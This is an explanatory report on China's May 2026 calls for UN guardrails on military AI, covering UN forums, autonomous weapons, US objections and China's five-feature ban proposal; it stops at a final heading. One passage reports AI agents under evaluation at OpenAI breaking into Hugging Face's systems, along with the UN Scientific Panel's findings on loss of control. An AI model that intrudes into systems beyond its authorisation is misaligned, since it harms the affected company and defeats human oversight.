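# Wang Yi's May 2026 call for UN guardrails on military AI

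## What military AI is and which UN bodies can set rules for it

On 26 May 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the UN Security Council in *Upholding the U.N. Charter, Reinvigorating the Role of the U.N.* (2026) that artificial intelligence (AI) needed "institutional guardrails with the U.N. at the center". Two days later, in *Reform and Improve Global Governance for a Better Future* (2026), he proposed to a China-led group of more than 60 states that governments "set clear guardrails for the military use and governance of AI".

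A guardrail here is a limit on what AI may do or on what people may do with it. Wang did not specify whether he meant a binding law, a political pledge or a rule that each country writes for itself, and he named no UN body to write it. Both choices matter because UN bodies differ in what they can decide and in how much of military AI their mandates allow them to discuss.

### Three uses of AI in war

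Military AI means any use of AI by armed forces, and much of it has little to do with firing weapons. When UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments for their views in 2025, they listed logistics, training, cyber defence, peacekeeping and sorting intelligence, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Some of those governments expected AI to make armed forces more precise and to protect civilians better. Most of the dispute concerns autonomous weapons, software that proposes targets, and AI in the command of nuclear forces. Speakers often treat these as a single issue, although a rule written for one may not cover the others.

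An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human action. The Harpy, an Israeli drone with a built-in warhead, has worked roughly this way since the 1990s. It circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives on a radar that matches its instructions. A person decides to launch it, but nobody approves the particular radar. The main worry is loss of human control. Whoever launches such a weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, and cannot take into account that a radar is beside a hospital. This kind of autonomy does not depend on recent AI, but recent AI could enable weapons that pick out vehicles or people, which are much harder to recognise reliably than a radar signal.

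A decision-support system recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a human. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, and that they knew the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described its software as a tool for analysts. If the reported figures are right, the program wrongly marked some 3,700 people, which is what critics mean by errors at scale. Speed makes this worse, because a person can hardly find a mistake in 20 seconds. Bruun and colleagues list the shrinking time for targeting decisions among the dangers that governments described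 to Guterres. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender, because a person approved each strike.

Nuclear command is the chain of sensors, communications and people through which a state detects an attack and orders a response. AI could enter it as a program that reads satellite and radar data and warns commanders of incoming missiles. A false alarm could then lead to escalation, a danger that predates modern AI. In September 1983 the Soviet Union's automated warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that putting AI into nuclear command would be a recipe for catastrophe and that humans alone must decide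 whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Keeping a human in charge of the launch order is a limited safeguard, though, because a commander whose whole picture of the attack comes from software may lack the time and the reasons Petrov had to doubt the warning.

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these uses. It requires combatants to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take precautions when attacking, and it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The General Assembly affirmed in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) that this law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Governments disagree about how much the law already requires. Bruun and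 colleagues report that in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that humanitarian law implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States replied that control and judgment are useful guidance on how to comply, but that existing law does not require them. Much of the argument over new rules depends on this disagreement, because governments that think existing law is sufficient will want to clarify it, while those that find a gap in it will want a treaty.

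### Treaties, declarations and national rules

A treaty legally binds only the states that join it. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 negotiated outside the UN, so no opponent could block the text, but China, Russia and the United States joined neither treaty. Negotiating a military AI treaty the same way would probably produce a strong text without the signatures of the countries that lead in the technology.

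A political declaration states what governments intend to do but does not legally bind them. A government that breaks its word damages its reputation at most. Governments can agree on a declaration quickly and can include uses that treaty negotiators might argue over for years. The United States launched one in November 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Some respondents to Guterres's request for views thought such efforts were useful but worried that, outside the UN, they would divide work on the issue and weaken talks that include every country.

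A national rule binds one country's own forces. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Such a rule applies to engineers and officers more directly than any treaty does, and a military can enforce it through its own chain of command. But it gives other countries little assurance, because the government that wrote it can change it without asking anyone. Treaties still depend on national rules in practice, because a weapons treaty does little until the states that joined it turn it into orders for their own forces.

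### What the Security Council, the General Assembly and the weapons convention can decide

The Security Council has the strongest powers. Under the UN Charter, all member states must carry out its decisions, even if they had no say in them. The Council used this power to make a general rule in 2004, when resolution 1540 ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state groups. A substantive decision needs nine votes among the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A permanent member can abstain and let a text pass, but the Council could not adopt a binding rule on military AI if either China or the United States voted against it.

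So far the Council has discussed AI at formal meetings in 2023 and 2024, and at another that South Korea convened in September 2025. According to Bruun and colleagues, the 2025 meeting was not meant to produce a decision. At the open debate in November 2026, Guterres, who cannot compel states to negotiate, repeated his call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does. Most resolutions need a simple majority, but those on questions classed as important under the Charter need two thirds. Resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, so a government takes on no legal duty by voting for or against one.

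The Assembly's influence lies in starting discussions. In December 2024 it asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. He received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states, and published a report in June 2025 that recommended "a dedicated and inclusive process". In December 2025 the Assembly responded by calling three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, told the meeting on 15 June that the military application of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). The exchanges were open to every state, and to companies, scholars and campaigners, and could cover decision-support systems. Their purpose was to share views, not to draft rules. The 31 states that submitted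 views were also far fewer than the 73 that had answered a similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons than on the rest of military AI.

An Assembly majority can also open treaty negotiations, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined. This route appeals to supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons because a handful of opponents cannot block the negotiations, though those opponents cannot be forced to sign the treaty.

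The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty rather than a UN body, but its members meet at the UN in Geneva. They can add protocols to it, each covering a particular kind of weapon and binding the states that accept it. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Governments agreed on it before such lasers had become a normal part of military arsenals, so advocates of early rules for autonomous weapons often cite it. But CCW members decide by consensus, and in practice one determined objector can block a protocol.

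Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has led the CCW's work on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or a political agreement. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for a two-tier structure: a ban on systems that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and limits on all others. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 member states that were ready to move to negotiations, while other governments held that existing law was enough and preferred to continue technical discussions.

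Even complete success in Geneva would have covered only part of military AI. The experts' mandate covers autonomous weapons, but not programs that propose targets to an officer or warning systems that advise a president. Because the CCW deals with armed conflict, the group can also do little about police use of autonomous weapons or their spread to armed groups. Delegates welcomed the chance to discuss both issues at General Assembly consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Most delegates still regarded the CCW as the best forum for the time being.

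### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created two AI bodies on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. People who heard the phrase "UN guardrails for AI" in 2026 might well have thought first of these newer bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI, somewhat as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and civil society.

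The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 from a list that the Secretary-General had drawn from more than 2,600 applicants. China and the United States have two members each. In March the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel says that the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

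By late 2026 the Panel had published a preliminary report in July and two shorter briefs. The report found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems were lacking (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The September brief, which the Panel introduced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at the American company OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Panel concluded that stopping those agents gave no assurance that humans could reliably control more capable ones. The other brief, which the UN Innovation Network listed in November as *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, covers what countries need in order to benefit from AI.

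The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and the more than 3,000 participants included over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The session produced a summary by the two co-chairs, which does not commit any government to anything. It sets out the main discussions and the points on which views seemed to converge: closing the gap between countries with and without AI, building skills and computing power, and protecting human rights and children. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

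Neither body may deal with military AI. The General Assembly limited the work of both to "the non-military domain" in the opening paragraph of resolution 79/325. The Panel cited the resolution as its reason for leaving military applications and autonomous weapons out of its July report. It also left out the malicious use of chemical and biological technology wherever it touches on military matters.

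The line between civilian and military AI is awkward to maintain. In their September brief, the Panel's members described loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, restrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own, which is nearly the same fear people have about autonomous weapons. They also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Yet they cannot consider what their findings mean for a drone or a targeting program. Guterres told the Security Council in November that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, and in the same speech he urged states to build their cooperation on the Panel and the Dialogue.

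Wang's general appeal of 26 May, for guardrails with the UN at the center, could draw on the Panel and the Dialogue. His appeal of 28 May concerned military use, which the restriction excludes, so governments have to take it to the CCW, the General Assembly or the Security Council, each with the limits described above. Governments could also change the two bodies' mandate to include military AI. Under the resolution, the Assembly may decide whether to continue their terms of reference at the session that opens in September 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both bodies, but it is not obliged to add military AI then.

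## What Wang Yi said at the UN on 26 and 28 May 2026

Wang made his first appeal on 26 May, while chairing a Security Council debate on the UN Charter. He made the second on 28 May, in an address to a group of governments that China had brought together around its ideas for reforming global governance. Neither meeting was about AI, and he raised military AI only at the second, in the last part of one sentence.

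### The Security Council, 26 May

The presidency of the Security Council rotates monthly among its members, and the president usually chooses the subject of one or two high-profile debates. China held the presidency in May 2026 and chose the UN Charter and the "UN-centred international system". It had chosen much the same subject in 2015, 2018, 2021 and 2025, according to *High-level Open Debate* (2026), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work. Representatives of more than 100 countries attended the debate, including over 20 foreign ministers and other senior officials, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Chairs United Nations Security Council High-Level Meeting* (2026).

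In a concept note for the meeting, China named four challenges to the Charter: the number of wars, mistrust between countries, weakening cooperation, and double standards in applying international law. China also sent speakers four guiding questions, which appear in UN Transcripts' *Open debate "Upholding the purposes and principles of the UN Charter* (2026). None was about AI, and the closest was how to adapt the UN-centred system to "new problems and challenges".

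The speech had five parts, on the Charter, the Security Council, development, global governance and the UN's own effectiveness. Wang discussed AI in the fourth part, between a call for climate action and a call for rules on outer space, the polar regions and cyberspace. In one sentence he said that AI carried "moral and security risks" and that the world needed to promptly create institutional guardrails centred on the UN. He gave no examples of these risks. Near the end, in a list of China's contributions to the UN system, he said that China was preparing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. He said nothing else about AI, and he did not mention armed forces or weapons in either sentence.

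He did not return to the subject afterwards either. He told reporters outside the chamber that the meeting had reached an important consensus. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi on the United Nations Security Council High-Level Meeting Reaching Consensus* (2026), participants agreed that the Charter was still valid, that the UN needed more capacity to act, that the world was becoming multipolar and that developing countries deserved a larger voice. UN Transcripts' *Wang Yi (China) on Upholding the purposes and principles* (2026) records questions about the Council's weak record on ending wars, the conflict between the United States and Iran, and the choice of the next Secretary-General, but none about AI.

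The UN's press summary of the debate, *Amid Relentless Conflict, Crisis, UN Remains Beacon of Hope*, records no other speaker taking up Wang's sentence. It quotes Wang on the law of the jungle and the duties of major countries but does not mention AI. The European Union's statement when the debate resumed two days later, published as *UN Security Council* (2026), does not mention AI either. Most speakers focused on Ukraine, Gaza, Iran and reform of the Council.

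### The Group of Friends of Global Governance, 28 May

The second audience, the Group of Friends of Global Governance, was smaller and friendlier. The group exists to support the Global Governance Initiative, a set of principles that President Xi Jinping announced in September 2025, including sovereign equality, the international rule of law and multilateralism. It started in December 2025 with 43 member states, according to *Beijing's Perspectives on a UN-Centred Global Order*, an essay by Rosemary Foot (2026), a scholar of Chinese foreign policy. By May it had more than 60. The foreign ministers of Pakistan, Turkmenistan, Cuba, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe attended the meeting, and the UN's Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed, briefed it.

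Wang began with five points on which he said the members already agreed, such as the central role of the UN and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, but AI was not among them. He then offered China's own nine "reform priorities" "for further discussion and consideration". The seventh was to establish rules for AI governance. He asked governments, in a single sentence, to put people first, support the UN as the main channel, keep the digital divide from widening, and set clear guardrails for military use. The rest of the passage promoted Chinese projects: WAICO, a plan to help other countries build AI skills, and a conference in Shanghai that July, to which he invited everyone present.

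Wang used stronger language about his next priority, outer space, where he opposed both "an arms race in and the weaponization of outer space". He did not use those words about AI. Opposing weaponization means objecting to the weapons themselves, whereas calling for guardrails accepts military AI within limits. The milder word suits a government that wants such limits while its own forces continue to acquire the technology. It would also suit most other large military powers, so Wang's choice of it does not by itself show bad faith.

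The members' *Joint Communiqué of the Meeting of the Group of Friends* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) did not adopt even the milder word. It mentions "governance of artificial intelligence" once, in a list of urgent challenges alongside threats to peace, sustainable development and climate change. It does not mention military AI, guardrails, WAICO or the nine priorities as a set. In the ministry's own summary, *Wang Yi Attends the Meeting of the Group of Friends* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the participants praise the Global Governance Initiative but say only that the nine priorities are in line with the UN's own reform plan for its 80th anniversary and that they look forward to discussing them in depth, stopping short of adopting them.

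The communiqué is short and general, so the omission may mean little. But the group would not easily have agreed on a joint line on military AI. Pakistan and Kazakhstan, which sent senior ministers or deputy ministers on 28 May, had joined Brazil's September 2025 statement in favour of negotiations on autonomous weapons. China is not among the 42 signatories that Bruun and colleagues list.

### The Chinese text, the English text and the press

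The English versions of the speeches are translations that differ from the Chinese in small ways that affect the meaning. The foreign affairs office of Yunnan province posted both speeches on 22 June, with the Chinese and English side by side.

In the Chinese version of the first speech, Wang refers to "ethical, security and other risks", a wider phrase than the English "moral and security risks". The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so he could just as easily be referring to an AI system that malfunctions in a hospital as to one that guides a missile. English readers of a Security Council speech will naturally take "security" in its military sense.

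The English version of the second speech has "clear guardrails", but the Chinese has no word for "clear". Wang uses the verb *huading*, which means to mark out or delimit, as with a boundary. A translator could defend "clear" as implied by that verb, but it would be a mistake to base an argument on the adjective, such as that China was demanding precise rules. The ministry's English summary omits "clear".

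The phrase "military use and governance of AI" is awkward in both languages. Guardrails normally limit what people do with a technology, and it is hard to see what a guardrail on governance would be. Wang may have meant guardrails for military use and a system to govern that use, or he may have meant military use and, separately, the governance of all AI. The first reading is more natural because the whole passage was already about AI governance, but the grammar allows both.

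In its summary of 26 May, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs shortened the AI sentence to a call for "institutional guardrails for artificial intelligence", omitting any mention of the UN or the risks. It also cut the reference to WAICO. The state newspaper China Daily did not mention AI in its report on that day's debate (Zhang, 2026, *China calls for defending UN Charter amid global challenges*).

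The same reporter did cover the AI passage of 28 May, in Zhang (2026), *China proposes reforms on AI, UN and global governance at UN meeting*, but merged two of its points. The China Daily article says China supports a central role for the UN in preventing a wider digital divide and in establishing "safeguards for the military application of artificial intelligence", which means Wang wanted the UN to take charge of military guardrails. The official English lists support for the UN as the main channel for AI governance separately from guardrails for military use, leaving listeners to connect the two. It is reasonable to connect them, and "UN guardrails on military AI" is a fair short description of the two speeches taken together, although Wang did not use the phrase in either.

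### What he left open

The speeches contain almost none of the detail needed to draft a rule. Wang did not say which weapons or programs he meant, and his words could apply equally to autonomous weapons, software that proposes targets and AI in nuclear command. He did not say whether the guardrails would be legally binding or where governments should negotiate them. He set no deadline, though on 26 May he used the word "prompt" about AI in general. He also did not say how governments could check each other's compliance. This omission is serious for software, because an inspector can count missiles but cannot tell from outside whether a drone's program waits for human approval.

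A general speech can include such details. At the Council's AI debate in September 2025, Secretary-General Guterres asked in a few sentences for a legally binding instrument, by 2026, to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control, according to the United Nations. He also used the word "guardrails", eight months before Wang did. Wang was also specific in the sentence just before his line on AI, where he asked for regular audits of the climate money and technology that countries had promised to others.

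Both speeches covered everything China wanted from the UN, and foreign ministers generally leave weapons law to their disarmament ambassadors. China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, set out proposals on military AI in Geneva less than three weeks later. On 17 June, Wang presented a white paper on global governance at a press conference in Beijing, where he called on countries to meet their obligations under the UN Charter, according to People's Daily's *Chinese FM urges fulfilling UN Charter obligations amid global challenges* (2026). The Straits Times' *China calls for more Global South voices to be heard at UN* (2026) called the briefing rare and led with his complaint that emerging economies have too little representation at the UN.

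The white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, goes further on weapons than either speech. In it, the Chinese government calls for a global AI framework under the UN, the prevention of an AI arms race and meaningful human control over weapons systems, according to TRT World's *China calls for global AI body, greater Global South representation*. Human control is a standard that governments can debate, and many already do in the Geneva talks. China's meaning depends on which weapons it would count as lacking such control, and it defines those narrowly.

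Both speeches contain a clue about how China may want AI rules to be agreed. Wang asked the Security Council to avoid "forcing through contentious proposals or initiatives" and asked its five permanent members to seek consensus. He was talking about the Council's work in general, but if China applies the same principle to AI, it will want rules that every major power has accepted, and it will be wary of a treaty that a majority of states writes over the objections of a few. Such rules would carry more weight in Washington, Moscow and Beijing than a treaty those governments had refused to sign, but requiring every major power's acceptance would also let any of the three hold up an agreement.

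### AI in the Security Council before and after the speeches

The Council had held three earlier meetings on AI, convened by Britain in July 2023, the United States in December 2024 and South Korea in September 2025. At the first, China's ambassador at the time, Zhang Jun, supported a central coordinating role for the UN in setting principles for AI. By May 2026 China had held this position for nearly three years, and it was routine in a Chinese speech to the Council.

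The Council returned to AI twice in the autumn, and China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, spoke both times. At a high-level meeting on AI and international security that France organised on 23 September, four guests from outside government spoke. They were Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. They talked mostly about the risks of the most advanced AI systems, including those that civilians use. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed ways for states to evaluate and verify what such systems can do. Wang had not included mechanisms of this kind in May.

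Fu said more about armed forces than Wang did. He told the Council that states should develop and use military AI prudently and responsibly, and should avoid strategic misjudgment and an arms race. He opposed using AI weapons in indiscriminate attacks or in deliberate attacks on civilians. He said humans must always hold final decision-making power. Xinhua reported the speech in Chinese in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

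Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, so that part of Fu's statement adds nothing to it. The part about final decisions might add a good deal, depending on which decision he meant. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from Lavender before approving it formally makes the final decision, and so does whoever launches a Harpy. If approval or launch is enough, much of what armies already do would meet Fu's standard. If a person must genuinely examine each target before deciding, the standard is demanding. Fu did not say which he meant, and he said what states should do without proposing a treaty to bind them.

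He was more pointed about access to technology, saying that every country has the right to choose its own AI products and services. He criticised exclusive "small circles" and pressure on countries to take sides, arguing that these would split technical standards, leave systems unable to work together and so create security dangers. He named no country, but the obvious target is the United States, which has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022 and asked its allies to do the same. Fu also repeated that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, and invited more countries to join WAICO, which existed by then.

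On 24 November the Council held an open debate on conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change. Fu warned that AI and unmanned systems could help to keep the peace but could also escalate conflicts. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he opposed overstretching the idea of national security, building technological barriers, inciting "bloc confrontation" and using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty. Xinhua's report does not include the September line on final human decisions, though Fu may have repeated it and Xinhua left it out. Judging by the two reports, China complains about technology blocs at least as consistently as it raises concerns about weapons.

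### The American objection

The United States had already rejected the central idea in Wang's first speech. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the Security Council that his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that good outcomes would come from free citizens, independent nations and cooperation between statesmen, not from bureaucratic management.

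This was a change from March 2024, when the United States, under President Biden, sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. The United States now objected to a general UN authority over AI but left room for agreements on particular dangers. The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

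In the UN's summary, the American speaker did not respond to Wang's May 2026 appeal. Michael DeSombre, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia and the Pacific, said that the UN should return to its core task of keeping international peace and security. He said that American foreign policy was "no longer beholden" to international institutions which, in his view, often sought to dissolve state sovereignty. According to the UN, he added that the United States was not rejecting multilateralism and wanted clarity and results. He was not talking about AI, but his argument by implication covers UN-centred AI rules.

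The United States has pressed this "back to basics" line since Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Security Council Report's *Upholding the UN Charter* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* reports that the United States stayed away from the informal exchanges on military AI that the General Assembly had called in Geneva that June. Washington's reluctance therefore extends to military AI, even though the "back to basics" line should make it a better subject for the UN than civilian AI, since weapons fall within the UN's core task of peace and security.

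Kratsios returned to the Council on 23 September 2026 and said that the rapid development of frontier AI was no reason to press the pause button, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report (Shang and Tan, 2026). The report gives his speech one sentence, which is too little to show whether he repeated his rejection of a year earlier, and gives no sign that he withdrew it. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write common rules within the UN and to build a global mechanism for governing AI. This put France, an American ally, closer to China's stated position on who should govern AI than to Washington's. Russia usually votes with China on such matters, but its delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and to proceed by consensus.

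### The Chinese answer, and what Beijing wants from the UN

Chinese officials reply that if the UN does not make the rules, American companies and the countries close to them will. Wang Lei, the foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber and digital affairs, made this argument at a conference in Geneva on 4 May, three weeks before Wang Yi's speeches. He cited an unnamed American company that had released a model with exceptional abilities in cyber attack and defence and had let only a small group of companies and institutions test it. According to the ministry's text, *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei* (2026), he objected that this replaced national rules with corporate ones and global governance with "small-circle governance". He then called for multilateral "guardrails for AI and cybersecurity", so the ministry was already using the word "guardrails" before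 Wang Yi's speeches.

This argument has some merit. If a model can find weaknesses in power grids everywhere, countries outside the small circle bear a risk they had no part in judging. But a company that limits access to such a model also keeps it from attackers, and opening the tests to every government would put it within reach of some that might misuse it. Wang Lei did not explain how a UN arrangement would handle that problem, but he said China was willing to hold talks on cybersecurity with the United States, which he described as another major cyber power.

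Foot gives the fullest independent reading of the 26 May speech. She thinks Beijing wants a UN in which governments make the decisions and UN staff carry them out, with little say in policy. Such a UN would protect governments from interference in their domestic affairs, put development first and strengthen China's own position. She reads Wang's stress on consensus as an attempt to limit what comes before the Security Council, and his remarks on the rule of law and double standards as veiled criticism of the United States. She also points out that Wang urged countries to pay their UN dues promptly while China was late in paying its own in full.

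Foot does not discuss AI, but her reading helps explain Wang's phrase about guardrails centred on the UN. If she is right, China would want a meeting of governments, each with a say over the outcome, rather than an international regulator with its own inspectors and powers. Kratsios's attack on centralized control would then not apply to much of what China is proposing, because China and the United States both value their sovereignty highly. They disagree about which governments should take part. Developing countries hold a large majority in the General Assembly, and many of them share China's complaints about restrictions on technology. The United States has more influence in smaller groups that it chooses itself.

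Besides prestige and rivalry, China may also be motivated by fear of miscalculation, a danger its officials raise repeatedly. It was in the concept note for the May debate, in Wang Lei's warning that AI leaves less time to respond to a cyber attack, and in Fu's speech in September. China has as much to lose as any country from a war that starts by mistake, and a government can worry about that sincerely while also using the subject to embarrass a rival. The speeches of May 2026 are compatible with either motive or both, since they did not commit China to any sacrifice.

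On 26 May Wang told member states to support the UN and not to walk out of treaties and organisations, "still less establish alternatives". That fits poorly with a passage a few paragraphs later, where he listed WAICO among the pillars that China was building for multilateralism. Chinese officials see no contradiction, and in September Fu praised WAICO and called the UN the main channel in the same speech. A government that distrusts China could fairly ask why AI cooperation needed a new organisation based in Shanghai.

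## Which autonomous weapons China says should be banned

China has described what it would ban most specifically in its papers for the CCW talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It supports a ban on lethal weapons that nobody can control or stop, that kill indiscriminately and that learn new behaviour on their own. In its 2022 paper, China limited the proposed ban to weapons with all of these features, and it is hard to name an existing weapon that has them all.

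### China's papers from 2016 to 2022

China asked for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) before it explained what the treaty should cover. In December 2016, it supported a binding protocol "to fill the legal gap", similar to the one on blinding lasers, according to Elsa Kania's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). China dropped this request in its next position paper, in April 2018, and defined LAWS by five features. On 13 April, a few days after that paper appeared, its delegation announced that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

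China confirmed that this ban "is limited to use only", according to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Armies could therefore go on developing, building and storing the weapons. Kania notes that on the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. There is a precedent for a ban that allows production. The blinding laser protocol forbids countries to use or transfer such lasers, but not to make them.

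In December 2021 China sent CCW members a broader paper, which its foreign ministry published as the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The paper covers all military AI and does not list weapons to ban. In it, China asked governments, especially those of major countries, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and to keep weapons under human control. China was less firm about stopping a weapon in action, writing that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time".

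China returned to the five features in August 2022, in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It proposed to sort autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which countries would prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

- Lethality: it carries a "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
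- Impossibility of termination: "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- Evolution: by interacting with its surroundings it learns on its own and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

The wording is nearly the same as in the 2018 passage that Kania quotes. In 2018, however, the features defined all LAWS, so a weapon that lacked even one of them would not have been covered by any rules on LAWS. In 2022 they defined only the weapons to be prohibited, and China accepted that other autonomous weapons needed regulation too, though the ban it proposed was as narrow as before.

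### Three weapons under the five-feature test

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition, a circling attack drone like the Harpy, towards an area where enemy tanks are operating. The munition's software recognises a tank and starts a dive at it without human approval, but the crew can abort the attack by radio until the last few seconds. Of the five features, this munition has only lethality. It does not meet China's standard of autonomy, because a crew that can step in throughout the flight still has control, even if it never does so. It also lacks the other three features, because the crew can terminate the attack, the munition attacks only tanks, and its software does not change in flight.

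Without the radio link, the same munition gains two more features, for a total of three, because the crew has no control after launch and cannot stop the attack. It still attacks only tanks and still does not learn.

Suppose the army sends out forty armed drones to destroy air-defence vehicles. The drones divide the targets among themselves, share their camera images and revise their own recognition software as they fly, in ways their designers did not foresee. Enemy jamming has cut them off from their operators, who cannot recall them. The swarm has every feature except indiscriminate killing, because it still targets a particular kind of vehicle.

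| | Munition with abort link | Munition without abort link | Learning swarm, cut off by jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy throughout the task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | No |
| Evolution | No | No | Yes |
| If a ban requires all five | Outside the ban | Outside the ban | Outside the ban |
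| If any one is enough | Inside the ban | Inside the ban | Inside the ban |

Some of these answers are debatable. If the operators could recall the swarm, it would have only two of the features. If its designers had tested the range of what it might learn, they could say that nothing it did exceeded their expectations, and China itself encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution. It is also unclear when mistakes become indiscriminate killing. A swarm that begins to mistake tractors for missile launchers endangers farmers, but it is still choosing targets, so it is not killing regardless of target.

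China cannot have meant that one feature is enough for a ban, because lethality is on the list and a rifle would qualify. In the same paper, China also wrote that the CCW is not intended to prohibit all conventional weapons. Under a more sensible broad reading, the ban would cover any weapon that is lethal and autonomous and has at least one of the other three features. It would include both the swarm and the munition without the link.

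The text supports the narrow reading. China proposed a legal instrument for weapons "with all of the five characteristics", and wrote only that countries "could consider" working towards one. The best evidence for a broader reading comes just before the list, where China wrote that the characteristics should "include but not limited to" the five. This allows negotiators to add characteristics, but it does not mean that having any one of them is enough for a weapon to be banned. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, each addition makes the ban narrower.

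Some weapons also fall into neither of China's two categories, acceptable and unacceptable. China described acceptable weapons as always under human control, open to suspension by a human at any time, and able to comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law. The munition without an abort link and the swarm do not fit that description, but they are not among the weapons China would ban either. China's position would be among the strictest in Geneva if it called for a ban on every weapon outside the acceptable category, but it has not proposed this.

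### Whether any real weapon would qualify

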